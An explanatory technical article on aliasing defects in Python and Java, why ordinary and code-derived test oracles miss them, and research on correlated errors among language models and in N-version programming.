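# Aliasing defects shared by code from related language models, and why a withheld oracle is needed to find them

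## What is an aliasing defect, and how does it pass an ordinary test?

An aliasing defect is a fault in which two references in a program share one mutable object although the specification requires them to be independent. A reference is a pointer to an object, held by a variable, a list slot or a dictionary entry. A mutable object is one that a program can change in place, such as a Python list or dictionary. A change made through one reference is visible through the other, so one part of the program can alter data that another part should have its own copy of, usually without causing an error message.

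The fault is old, but it matters in a new way now that large language models write programs and often the tests for them. Models of one family, meaning models that share a developer and much of their training data, training method or ancestry, may make the same mistake in programs they generate separately. The resulting shared wrong behaviour is called a convergent error. Every test depends on a test oracle, which decides whether the program's behaviour on a given input is correct. Tests can miss the mistake because the builder (the model or coding agent that writes the program) may carry one misunderstanding into both the code and the oracle. One remedy is an independent oracle, whose expected answers do not come from the builder's code or its interpretation of the specification. The oracle is also withheld if the builder cannot see its tests and answers while writing the program.

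Researchers have measured shared coding errors in general, but no study appears to have counted aliasing defects by model family. Applying the general results to aliasing defects is therefore an inference, and it depends a good deal on how these defects work.

### References and copies in Python

Assignment in Python binds a name to an object without copying the object, as the Python documentation's *copy* page explains, so `b = a` gives one list a second name. Function calls work the same way. A call passes a reference to the object, according to the Python documentation's *More Control Flow Tools* chapter, so a function that appends to a list it receives changes the caller's list. Python also doesn't copy a value when code reads it from a container. Stanford's *Python No Copy / is* page shows that fetching a list from a dictionary and appending to it changes the dictionary's contents.

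A programmer has to request a copy explicitly and choose how deep it goes. A shallow copy duplicates only the outer container and fills it with references to the original's contents. A deep copy also duplicates the mutable objects inside, at every level of nesting. The choice matters only for objects that contain other objects, which includes most records in real programs. The common idioms are all shallow: `record.copy()` or `dict(record)` for a dictionary, and the full slice `items[:]` for a list. To make a deep copy, the programmer must import the `copy` module and call `copy.deepcopy`.

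Sharing does no harm where nothing can change. Numbers, strings and tuples are immutable, and as Batchelder, in *Python Names and Values*, points out, immutable values cannot alias in any way that matters, because every operation on them makes a new object. (A tuple that holds a list is a halfway case. Nobody can swap the list for another one, but anyone with a reference to it can still append to it.)

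### A record store in three versions

Consider a small Python class that stores records under keys. Its contract has two clauses:

- `put(key, record)` saves the value of the record as it stands at that moment.
- `get(key)` returns an independent copy of the saved value.

Records are plain data, dictionaries whose values are strings, numbers, lists or further dictionaries. Here are three attempts at the class.

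```python
import copy

class NoCopyStore:
    def __init__(self):
        self._data = {}

    def put(self, key, record):
        self._data[key] = record

    def get(self, key):
        return self._data[key]

class ShallowCopyStore(NoCopyStore):
    def put(self, key, record):
        self._data[key] = copy.copy(record)

    def get(self, key):
        return copy.copy(self._data[key])

class DeepCopyStore(NoCopyStore):
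    def put(self, key, record):
        self._data[key] = copy.deepcopy(record)

    def get(self, key):
        return copy.deepcopy(self._data[key])
```

Four short tests, or probes, distinguish them. Each starts with an empty store. The helper `fresh()` builds a new dictionary and a new list every time a probe calls it.

```python
def fresh():
    return {"name": "Ada", "tags": ["new"]}

def probe_1(store):      # round trip
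    store.put("r1", fresh())
    assert store.get("r1") == fresh()

def probe_2(store):      # change a field after put
    record = fresh()
    store.put("r1", record)
    record["name"] = "Grace"
    assert store.get("r1") == fresh()

def probe_3(store):      # append to the caller's list after put
    record = fresh()
    store.put("r1", record)
    record["tags"].append("vip")
    assert store.get("r1") == fresh()

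def probe_4(store):      # edit the returned list, then get again
    store.put("r1", fresh())
    store.get("r1")["tags"].append("vip")
    assert store.get("r1") == fresh()
```

| Probe | No copy | Shallow copy | Deep copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Put, then get and compare | pass | pass | pass |
| 2. Change a top-level field of the caller's record after put | fail | pass | pass |
| 3. Append to a nested list in the caller's record after put | fail | fail | pass |
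| 4. Edit a nested list returned by get, then get again | fail | fail | pass |

The defect in the no-copy store is easy to see once someone looks for it. The caller's variable and the store's dictionary entry refer to the same record, so any later edit the caller makes to that record also changes the stored value.

The shallow version copies each record but still fails. When the caller puts a record, the store makes a new outer dictionary with its own `name` and `tags` entries, but the `tags` entry refers to the caller's list. Assigning "Grace" to the caller's `name` field makes the caller's dictionary refer to a different string and leaves the store's dictionary unchanged, so probe 2 passes. Appending "vip" to the caller's list changes the one list that both dictionaries share, so the store's record now has two tags where the contract allows one. Copying again inside `get` does not help,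 because that copy is also shallow and returns a third reference to the same list.

Whether a test exposes the fault can depend on how the tester writes the change. `record["tags"].append("vip")` alters the shared list. `record["tags"] = record["tags"] + ["vip"]` builds a new list and leaves the old one unchanged, so a version of probe 3 with this line would pass on the shallow store. `record["tags"] += ["vip"]` exposes the fault because `+=` changes a list in place, even though it looks like shorthand for the previous line. An introductory example in the Python documentation describes appending to a list as equivalent to building a longer list with `+`, which is true there because no other part of the program holds a reference to the list.

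Copying in only one of `put` and `get` fixes half of the defect. If `put` makes a deep copy and `get` returns the stored record itself, the store passes the first three probes and fails the fourth. If `get` makes the deep copy and `put` stores the caller's record itself, the store fails probes 2 and 3 and passes probe 4. The first version would pass a suite that tests only what happens to the caller's record after `put`.

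The deep version meets the contract for plain data, but `deepcopy` has limits. During each pass, it keeps a table of the objects it has already copied, which lets it handle a record that contains itself. Because of the same table, if a record's home and billing addresses are one shared dictionary, they will also be one dictionary in the copy, separate from the caller's. A class may also define its own deep-copying behaviour and so keep some of its parts shared with the original. A deep copy can also duplicate data that the program meant to share.

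### What a test has to do

To find the fault through the program's behaviour, a test has to create the alias, change the object through one reference, and then read it through the other. If any step is missing, the three stores behave identically. Probe 1 creates the alias in the two faulty versions but never changes the object.

Most tests of a storage class, like probe 1, store a value, retrieve it, and check that the two are equal. Equality in Python compares contents, so this check cannot tell a faithful copy from the original. Hunner (2022) distinguishes equality from identity, which is whether two references lead to the same object, and observes that Python programmers check equality very often and identity very rarely. The equality check is weakest for the no-copy store, which has the worst fault, because a test that puts `record` into that store and then asserts `store.get("r1") ==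 record` compares the object with itself.

An identity check can find sharing without any mutation. The assertion `store.get("r1") is not record` correctly fails on the no-copy store. It passes on the shallow store because the outer dictionary is new, so the tester would have to compare the two nested `tags` lists as well. Applying the check to every object would also be wrong, since `deepcopy` returns the same object for a string, which is harmless.

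Coverage measures do not help much. Probe 1 executes every line of `put` and `get` in all three versions, and since the methods contain no branches, it covers every branch as well. A coverage report for the shallow store would show 100 per cent despite the fault. Coverage records which lines ran, but the fault depends on the order of events across several calls, and the decisive event, the append, happens in the caller's code rather than in the store. In a large program, that caller may be far from the store. Batchelder remarks on how far the change can be from the place where somebody is surprised by it.

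A test can also contain the fault it is meant to detect. Suppose a tester writes probe 3 with a line `expected = record` before the append, and compares the result of `get` with `expected` at the end. `expected` is then another alias of the caller's record, so the append changes the expected answer too. The no-copy and shallow stores both return the altered tags and pass. The deep-copy store returns the tags as they were at the time of `put`, as the contract requires, and fails. Writing `expected = record.copy()` does not fix this, because that copy is shallow and shares the list. The probes above avoid the problem by building the expected value separately from a literal. Someone who believes that `.copy()` separates two records completely will make the same mistake in both the store and the test, so the faulty store will pass.

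Whether the stores are faulty depends on the contract. In *Facts and myths about Python names and values*, Batchelder argues that having two names for one changing value is normal in Python programs, not a bug in the language, and that programs would be unbearably slow if every assignment copied its value. If a store's contract specified that `get` returns the live record and that edits to it take effect at once, the no-copy class would be correct and the deep-copy class would be wrong, because a caller's edits would vanish. So nobody can tell from the class alone whether it contains an aliasing defect. Some languages restrict aliasing through their type systems, but in Python or Java the promise of independence usually exists only in a sentence of the specification, and a reader who skips the words "as it stands at that moment" misses the one piece of information that determines the right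 answer.

### Other forms of the same fault

A mutable default argument produces sharing between calls. Take a helper that makes records for the store:

```python
def new_record(name, tags=[]):
    return {"name": name, "tags": tags}
```

Python evaluates the default value once, when it defines the function, not at each call. Every record that a caller creates without tags refers to the same list, so tagging one of those customers tags them all. In the documentation's example, a function appends its argument to a default list and returns the list; three calls with 1, 2 and 3 return lists of one, two and three items. The usual repair is to make the default `None` and create the list inside the function. The first call returns the right answer, so a test that calls the function once will pass. Two tests that each pass alone may fail when run in one order in the same process but pass in the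 other, because the default list persists between tests.

People building grids can create an aliasing defect by repeating an inner list. The expression `[[0] * 8] * 8` looks and prints like an eight-by-eight board, but the multiplication repeats a reference to one row eight times. In *Names and values*, Batchelder sets the upper-left cell to 1, and a 1 appears at the start of every row. A test that checks only the board's size or initial contents will pass.

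Experienced programmers are also confused by this. In a thread on Python's education mailing list that includes a reply from the language's creator (van Rossum 2002, *how to make clear*), one participant had proposed copying the row before the multiplication, then realised that even a deep copy there makes no difference, because it yields one new row and the multiplication still repeats the reference to it. In 2015, Steven D'Aprano, one of Python's developers, objected on the Python bug tracker to documentation that described the operation as making "shallow copies" (*interning and list comprehension leads to unexpected behavior*). He had just misread the phrase to mean that the items are copied, even though he knew they are not. Python's official FAQ also covers the simpler case in which a change to list `y` also changes list `x`.

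Overlapping buffers cause a similar defect in low-level code. A routine that copies data from one region of memory to another may assume that the regions are separate. If they overlap, writing to the destination can overwrite parts of the source that the routine has not yet read. For example, if a routine shifts the list 1, 2, 3, 4 one place to the right by copying each element into the next slot, starting from the left, it produces 1, 1, 1, 1 instead of 1, 1, 2, 3. C therefore has two standard functions, `memcpy` for regions that do not overlap and `memmove` for regions that may. A test that uses two separate buffers cannot distinguish `memcpy` from `memmove`.

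### A copy that was not deep: Jsoup's Safelist

The record store is invented, but jsoup, a widely used Java library for reading and cleaning HTML, has had almost exactly the same shallow-copy fault. Its `Safelist` class holds the tags and attributes that the cleaner lets through, and the class's copy constructor builds a new safelist from an existing one. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2026) reproduces a faulty version of this constructor from GitHub Recent Bugs, a collection of real faults in open-source Java projects.

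They say the constructor reuses references to the original's internal collections, so later changes to the original reach the copy. The fault in the code is slightly more specific. The constructor creates a new object with its own collections, then fills them from the original with Java's `addAll` and `putAll`. This is enough for the set of tag names, whose members do not change, but not for the table of attributes, which maps each tag to a set of permitted attributes. `putAll` copies only the references to those sets, so the original and the copy share them. The result is a shallow copy by the definition above, although the comment over the constructor describes it as a deep copy.

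The test that reveals the bug follows the sequence of probe 3. It creates one safelist, copies it into a second, adds an attribute named "invalidAttribute" to the first, and asserts that the second does not accept that attribute as safe. On the faulty version, this assertion fails. A test that stopped after the copying and checked that both lists permit the same things would have passed. Even the full sequence could miss the bug if the tag had no permitted attributes when the constructor ran, because there would be no inner set to share and the new attribute would go only into the first list's table. The bug is a problem in a class that filters untrusted HTML, because a programmer who relaxes the rules in one place may unknowingly relax them in another.

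In this case, an oracle derived from the code could also build the bug into the test. Bodicoat and colleagues note that automatic test generators such as EvoSuite and Randoop typically rely on regression oracles, which take the current version's behaviour as correct. Given the same sequence of calls, such a tool would generate an assertion that the second safelist accepts "invalidAttribute", because it does so in the current code. The test would pass until somebody fixed the bug, and then it would fail.

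In their own experiment, the researchers delete the assertion from tests like this one and ask a language model to write a replacement. The test already makes the copy and changes the original, so the model only has to work out what should be true afterwards. A builder writing tests from scratch must also think of changing the original, the step that ordinary tests leave out.

### Aliasing in a debugging benchmark

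*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) includes two aliasing defects in its list of bug types. The paper describes a method for turning collections of working programs into debugging exercises. A language model inserts a bug, and other models then try to repair it with as few edits as possible. To get a variety of bugs, the researchers give the inserting model the list as examples. Under the heading "Assignment", "Mutability Trap" refers to mutable default arguments that cause unintended shared state across calls, and "List Multiplication Surprise" refers to repeated references to one inner list.

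Copy depth has no entry of its own, but it appears in a comparison with mutation testing, which makes small deliberate changes to a program and counts how many the tests detect. One of the default changes in mutmut, a mutation tool for Python, replaces `deepcopy` with `copy`. The researchers list it under "List Multiplication Surprise" because shallow copying and list multiplication both leave inner objects shared. This change is a good measure of a test suite for the record store. If it is made only in `put`, only the third probe detects it, and if it is made only in `get`, only the fourth does. Neither mutmut nor PIT, the equivalent tool for Java, has a default change that produces a mutable default argument, and the table lists the copy-depth change for mutmut only. A high score from such a tool is therefore weak evidence that a test suite detects aliasing defects in general.

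The benchmark gives limited information about how often models miss these faults, because it groups results by heading, and "Assignment" also covers faults unrelated to sharing, such as a variable that hides a built-in name. The researchers also keep an inserted bug only if the program's existing unit tests fail on it, which is sensible because they need to know when a repair has worked. But if those tests are all round trips, an inserted shallow copy would pass them, and the researchers would discard it. An optional check on the tests has the same limit as any coverage measure, since it requires only that some test execute each line where a bug might go.

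The remaining aliasing faults are those that existing tests already catch, and they may be easier to repair. In an early pilot with simple changes of the kind mutation tools make, leading models scored at least 90 per cent on both passing the tests and keeping their edits precise. The pilot covered such changes in general and did not isolate copy depth. But its models had been warned that the program contained a bug, whereas a builder that has just written the shallow store and seen its round-trip test pass has no such warning.

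## Why would related models write the same defect?

Two models may separately write the shallow-copy record store for any of several reasons, and what would help depends on the reason. If both learned the fault from the same training material, a model from another family may avoid it. If the contract was vague, or the task is hard for models in general, a different model will probably make the same mistake.

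The most obvious possible cause is the code the models were trained on. A language model learns to program largely by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of existing code, much of it public. If that collection contains far more calls to `.copy()` than to `deepcopy`, the model will tend to write `.copy()`. Most of those calls may be correct in their original programs, but the same call is wrong for records with nested lists.

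Developers then train the model further, on human ratings, automatic tests or the outputs of another model. If the tests are all round trips, the shallow store earns the same reward as the deep one. Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, can also pass on coding patterns, sometimes between companies. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on records of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 repairing bugs. The resulting model derives from models at two companies, so a developer's name doesn't always show which models are related.

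A model may also use the most familiar solution without having seen a faulty example. The contract asks for a copy, and Python dictionaries have a method called `copy`. The call is short and needs no import, but it only partly fixes the sharing. Adding it to the no-copy store makes probe 2 pass, which could persuade anyone that the sharing is gone.

The remaining two explanations have little to do with training. If the contract said only that `get` "returns a copy", the shallow store would satisfy a reasonable reading of it, since a shallow copy counts as a copy in Python. The jsoup bug and the mailing-list confusion over repeated rows also suggest that aliasing is hard for people too. *Steps towards a theory and calculus of aliasing* (Meyer, 2010) argues that the risk of confusion is highest when an object can acquire a new name at any moment, and a record acquires one whenever a caller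 passes it to `put`.

These explanations make different predictions.

| Cause | Where overlap should be greatest | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Common training code | Within a family, and to some extent between families that use the same public code | A task unlike anything in that code |
| Shared post-training or distillation | Within a family, and between a teacher model and its students | Using models from before that stage |
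| Familiar solution | Among any models that know the usual solution | Wording that rules the usual solution out |
| Ambiguous specification | Across all families | Stating that nested lists must be separate |
| Task hard for every programmer | Across all families, and among people | Flat records with nothing nested inside |

Several causes can operate at once, so finding the same fault in two programs does not identify any one of them.

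### Bugs reproduced from old code

The clearest evidence that models repeat faults from existing code comes from Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*. They used 546 faults from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs and their fixes in open-source Java projects, leaving out cases where the fix only added or deleted code. For each fault, they gave a model the code up to the faulty line and compared the next line it wrote with the original bug and the developers' fix. A single line can't run on its own, so they classified each one by textual similarity as identical to the bug, closer to the bug, identical to the fix, closer to the fix, or too unlike either.

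On average, each of the seven models wrote about 151 lines that were identical or closer to the fix and 149 that were identical or closer to the bug. The researchers say that 44.44 per cent of the lines in the second group were identical to the historical bugs, but this figure doesn't follow from the study's own table. The average of the seven models' rates is 36.7 per cent, and pooling their results gives 39.8 per cent, or 415 of 1,043 lines. Exact copies of the old bug make up about 11 per cent of everything the models wrote.

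Nobody ran the completions, so a line that resembles the bug more than the fix isn't necessarily wrong. Ten volunteers who classified a sample of 300 completions agreed with the automatic categories in about 84 per cent of cases. The exact copies are firmer evidence, because in those cases the model wrote the same line that the project's developers later corrected.

The rates differ a good deal between models. Of the bug-side lines, 82.6 per cent were exact copies for GPT-4o, 51.1 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 38.3 per cent for GPT-4, all from OpenAI, while Google's Gemma-7B had the lowest rate at 15.0 per cent. GPT-4o reproduced the historical bug exactly 152 times and the historical fix 151 times, roughly as one would expect if its training data included both versions of many files and the preceding lines did not indicate which should come next. But these totals are for each model separately,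 so they don't show how often two models reproduced the same bug, which a claim about convergence would need.

Guo and colleagues repeated the test on ConDefects, a set of newer faults, from October 2021 to September 2023, that were less likely to be in the training data. GPT-4o's rate of exact copies fell to 20.6 per cent (117 of 567 bug-side lines), while Gemma-7B's rose slightly to 19.4 per cent. GPT-4o still wrote about as many bug-side lines (567) as fix-side lines (542). Memorised files therefore probably explain many of GPT-4o's exact copies in the older, much-used collection, but not its continued tendency to write lines close to the bug.

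The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, on the original 546 faults. Its rate was 36.5 per cent, so the effect was not confined to models that answer immediately. All of these models are now old, and the percentages should not be taken as estimates for current systems. They are also a poor guide to the record store, an invented class with no old version for a model to reproduce. Training code could influence what models write for that class only through how often an idiom appears, which this experiment did not measure.

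### Mistakes shared by unrelated models

Models from different developers also make the same mistakes, sometimes down to the details. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) gave six models from six developers programming tasks from four benchmarks, then examined the code for the 114 tasks that all six failed. In one task, the program receives a string of square brackets and must decide whether some valid subsequence has one pair inside another. All six models treated this as the standard balanced-brackets problem and used a stack with an early return, so their programs stopped at the first sign of nesting without checking that there was enough of it.

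Models from different families made the same error, which seems to fit the familiar-solution explanation. The researchers call this pattern "wrong problem mapping" and recorded it in 45 of the 114 tasks. It could also affect the record store. Many simple stores are thin wrappers around a dictionary, and their `get` returns the stored object itself. A model that mistook the contract for that of such a store would write the no-copy version.

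A weaker model sometimes fails less often than a stronger one. Llama-3.3-70B had the fewest failures on the hardest of the four benchmarks, although it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4 on the other three. Sharifloo and colleagues found that it often succeeded by taking the prompt literally. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 followed networking convention and skipped two reserved addresses in a range, while Llama tried every address, as the prompt required. A model that knows conventions well may be more likely to follow them even when the specification requires something else.

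Ambiguity accounts for some of the shared failures too. In the same benchmark, some prompts left out details that the tests required, such as the column names in an output file. A model passed only if its guess matched or its code was flexible enough to handle alternatives. Such failures are weak evidence of the models' ability. The record store's contract is clearer because it specifies an "independent copy", but it doesn't mention nested lists, so a reader has to infer that they must be independent too.

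A requirement can also lie outside the part of the program a model is working on. In a small comparison reported in *Learning to Code with Context* (2025), models had to add features to an existing project, and almost all of them, whatever their family, left out a necessary entry in a resource file. Only Qwen3-235B recognised that the file needed updating, and its solution still needed corrections. Aliasing is loosely similar, because the fault is revealed by code outside that part, in a caller that edits its record after `put`.

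Difficulty is harder to assess. Sharifloo and colleagues measured the length, branching, nesting and other features of correct solutions, and found a clear association with failure on only one benchmark, LiveCodeBench. On the other three, the association was weak and not statistically significant. Such measures would miss the difficulty of the record store, because its shallow and deep versions have the same number of lines, branches and function calls, and differ only in the name of the function they call.

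### Measuring the overlap in models' errors

Two large studies measure how often models make the same errors, though on multiple-choice questions rather than code. In one of them, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. This avoids treating two models as similar merely because both are usually right.

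The first dataset covers 71 models on 14,042 questions from the HELM leaderboard. Each question has three wrong options, so two models that both answer wrongly would agree a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair agreed 60 per cent of the time. The second dataset covers 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, where average agreement was 42.3 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent expected by chance.

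The study separates the effect of a shared developer from that of accuracy. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and a shared base architecture with another 7.6. On HELM, where architecture was often unknown, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more on HELM. By the study's estimates, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree about 13.5 points more often than an average pair on HELM, and about 5 points more often on Hugging Face. So models from one family share more errors, but two accurate models from different families may share more than two mediocre ones from the same family.

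Some pairs of models made similar errors for no known reason. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed, which were about 22 per cent of the total. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A user who picked them as independent models could not have seen the similarity from their names.

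Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure they call CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It takes into account the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its final choice. The formula is:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one according to its own probabilities, averaged over all the questions. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Suppose each model gives the correct answer an average probability of 0.6 on questions with four options. Independent models would agree on the correct answer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 and on the same wrong answer with probability 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 3, so expected agreement is about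 0.41. If the observed agreement were 0.60, CAPA would be about 0.32. A CAPA of zero means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Because they excluded pairs from the same developer, this result does not measure the size of a family effect. It suggests that choosing a model from a different developer provides less independence as models improve.

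Their attempt to explain the trend is preliminary. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, which counts against difficulty as the main cause. The trend was stronger in models with instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, so post-training may make unrelated models more alike. Earlier work on code by Wu and others (2024), which Kim and colleagues cite, is consistent with this. It found that the programs a model writes vary less than the programs in its training data. Changing the prompt or the randomness of the output does not fix this, and training on human feedback makes it worse.

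There are good reasons not to apply the multiple-choice percentages to programs. A question has a fixed list of wrong answers, often written to be tempting, but a program can be wrong in any number of ways, so chance agreement has no obvious rate. Comparing the text of programs is also unreliable, because the same fault can be written in different ways and similar-looking programs can behave differently. Goel and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions partly because measures of similarity for free text are sensitive to style and syntax. With code, researchers can at least run the programs on the same inputs and count coincident failures, meaning inputs on which two or more programs fail.

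There are unusually few ways to choose the wrong copy depth. The record store has three obvious options (no copy, a shallow copy and a deep copy), and only the deep copy is correct, so two models that both choose wrongly would pick the same option half the time by chance. Even different wrong choices can produce the same result. For example, in probe 3, the no-copy and shallow stores return the same incorrect record. Some convergence is therefore likely whenever models fail at this task, even without shared training. To show a family effect, a study would have to find more overlap within families than expected from the models' separate failure rates.

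### The missing count of aliasing defects

No experiment seems to have counted copy, aliasing or input-mutation defects by model family. The nearest evidence is in *BugPilot*. Sonwane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 create bugs in existing Python projects so they could train other models to repair them, and used a language model to sort the bugs into types. One type covers copy semantics, mutability aliasing and in-place mutation of inputs. When the researchers told Claude to introduce subtle bugs on purpose, most of the bugs were of this type or involved inconsistent state. But their prompt had suggested shared references, missing copies and mutable default arguments, so the high share reflects the prompt.

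They also asked Claude to add a feature while preserving everything that already worked, and kept the cases where it accidentally broke something. These bugs were spread more evenly over the types, in proportions close to those of bugs from real project histories. That distribution shows no sign of a special weakness for aliasing, but the method could easily have missed one because it counted a bug only if an existing test failed, the same filter that limits *Precise Debugging Benchmark*. Only one model created the bugs, so model families can't be compared either.

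Larger surveys of coding errors have a similar gap. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) classified 86,726 programs that had failed to compile or had crashed, written by seven models in C, C++, Java and Rust. The types of error varied strongly between models and languages, although every model made basic mistakes such as omitting imports. The survey did not cover programs that, like the shallow record store, ran normally but returned a wrong answer, because judging those requires knowing what the program was meant to do.

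A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could ask several models from each of several families to write the store many times, run probes 3 and 4 on every version, and compare the overlap within families with the overlap between them. Repeating the test with a contract that mentions nested lists would show how much of the overlap came from the contract's wording.

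## How often do separately generated programs fail together?

In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams each write a program for the same specification. The system runs every program on each input and uses the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million. The benefit depends heavily on that independence, which engineers widely assumed for some years.

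### The 1986 experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same Pascal program without discussing it. The program was part of an imaginary anti-missile system. It takes a set of radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

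Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They drew a different set of tests for each program, because a common set might have filtered out faults that the programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 output values per input with those of a reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. The expected figure comes from *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a Shape of Code blog post comparing this experiment with a recent repetition. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs. A shared education doesn't seem to explain this, since every common fault in the preliminary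 analysis involved students from both universities.

Some of the shared faults were simple gaps in reasoning. To check whether three points lie on a line, more than one student tested whether the angle at one of them was zero and forgot that 180 degrees also gives a line. This fault made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of those. But programs can also contain the same mistake and rarely fail together. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the limited-precision comparison function they had to use. This fault made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times.

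Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and they limited that finding to the program they had studied. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had sometimes misdescribed it. The results were partly favourable to voting. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that when Knight and Leveson considered every possible group of three programs, the average group was about ten times as reliable as the average single program. But the groups varied widely, and some were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

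### Why separate work does not make failures independent

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already given a mathematical reason to expect such results. Of all the programs that people might write for a specification, a proportion θ(x) fail on input x. A program picked at random and run on a random input from normal use fails with probability p, the average of θ over those inputs.

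Now suppose that two teams each write a program without any contact. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over the inputs gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The first term, p², is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which is never negative and is zero only when θ is the same for practically every input. So if some inputs are harder than others, even programs written in isolation will, on average, fail together with probability greater than p². A failure by one program is evidence that the input is hard, which raises the chance that the other fails too.

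Suppose half of all programs fail on the same 1 per cent of inputs and none fail on the rest. Then p, the probability that a program fails on a random input, is 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005, and two programs fail together with probability 0.5² × 0.01, or 0.0025. Assuming independence gives 0.005², or 0.000025, which is 100 times too low. The size of this error depends only on the share of inputs affected, so if a fault affects one input in a thousand, the estimate is 1,000 times too low, whatever share of the programs contain the fault.

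Aliasing defects should follow this pattern. An input to the record store is a whole sequence of calls. For the shallow-copy fault, θ would be zero on ordinary round trips, and on the rarer sequences that expose the fault it would equal the share of stores that contain it. Under the model, whatever that share is, when one faulty store fails, another faulty store should nearly always fail too.

The model also shows when a majority vote can help. Eckhardt and Lee count the vote as a failure whenever more than half the programs fail, even if their wrong outputs differ. The table gives the chance of failure on one input.

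| Share of programs that fail on the input | One program | Vote of three | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

Voting works well against uncommon mistakes but increases failures when most programs share the mistake. In the worked example, half the programs fail on the hard inputs, so a vote of any odd number of versions fails as often as a single version, at a rate of 0.005.

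Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ for real software, so they used invented distributions. In one fairly mild case, no input caused more than 10 per cent of the programs to fail, and an average program failed on about two inputs in 10,000. The system needed 17 versions to bring the chance of failure below one in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if the versions had failed independently.

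Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that come from different development methods. Each method has its own function, θA or θB, and the chance that one program from each fails is:

P(both fail) = E[θA θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is negative when inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B. The two programs then fail together less often than independent ones would. One could apply this to language models by treating two model families as the two methods. Suppose that half of each family's programs fail on 1 per cent of inputs. If that 1 per cent is different for each family, programs from the two never fail together. If a vague sentence in the specification causes the same error in both families, their programs fail on the same 1 per cent, and a version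 from the second family is no more useful than another version from the first.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make each version more reliable but the versions less diverse. For example, if every team debugs with the same round-trip tests, a shallow copy that those tests miss can remain in all the versions after the differences between them are gone.

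### The same specification, given to coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with language models in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, June 2026). They used 23 models across five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode). Each model wrote the program once each in Python, Rust and Pascal, making 69 configurations. The agents received the original specification, 15 examples of inputs and outputs, and a reference version of the comparison function.

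Forty-eight of the 69 versions passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Of the other 21, 12 didn't produce the required program, five crashed immediately and four returned a wrong answer. The researchers ran the 48 accepted versions on the same million random inputs. Their oracle was a Python reference program that they had checked with 82 unit tests. They counted a failure if any of the 241 output values differed from the oracle's.

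Twenty-seven versions never failed, while the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if the versions failed independently. The difference is about 29 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

Coincident failures were 3.7 times the expected number, compared with a tenfold excess in 1986. The worst version inflates the expected number because it fails so often that other versions overlap with it by chance. By simple arithmetic, pairs that include it account for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. The excess is much larger within each language, with 419 coincident failures in each, compared with 24 expected in Python, five in Rust and three in Pascal. The count also treats an input the same whether two versions fail on it or many more.

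The researchers then compared the versions in pairs, using a correlation that equals 1 when both fail on exactly the same inputs. They could calculate it only for the 210 pairs in which both versions failed at least once.

| Pairs | With a defined correlation | Failing on exactly the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent | 52 | 34 (65%) |
| Different agents | 158 | 87 (55%) |

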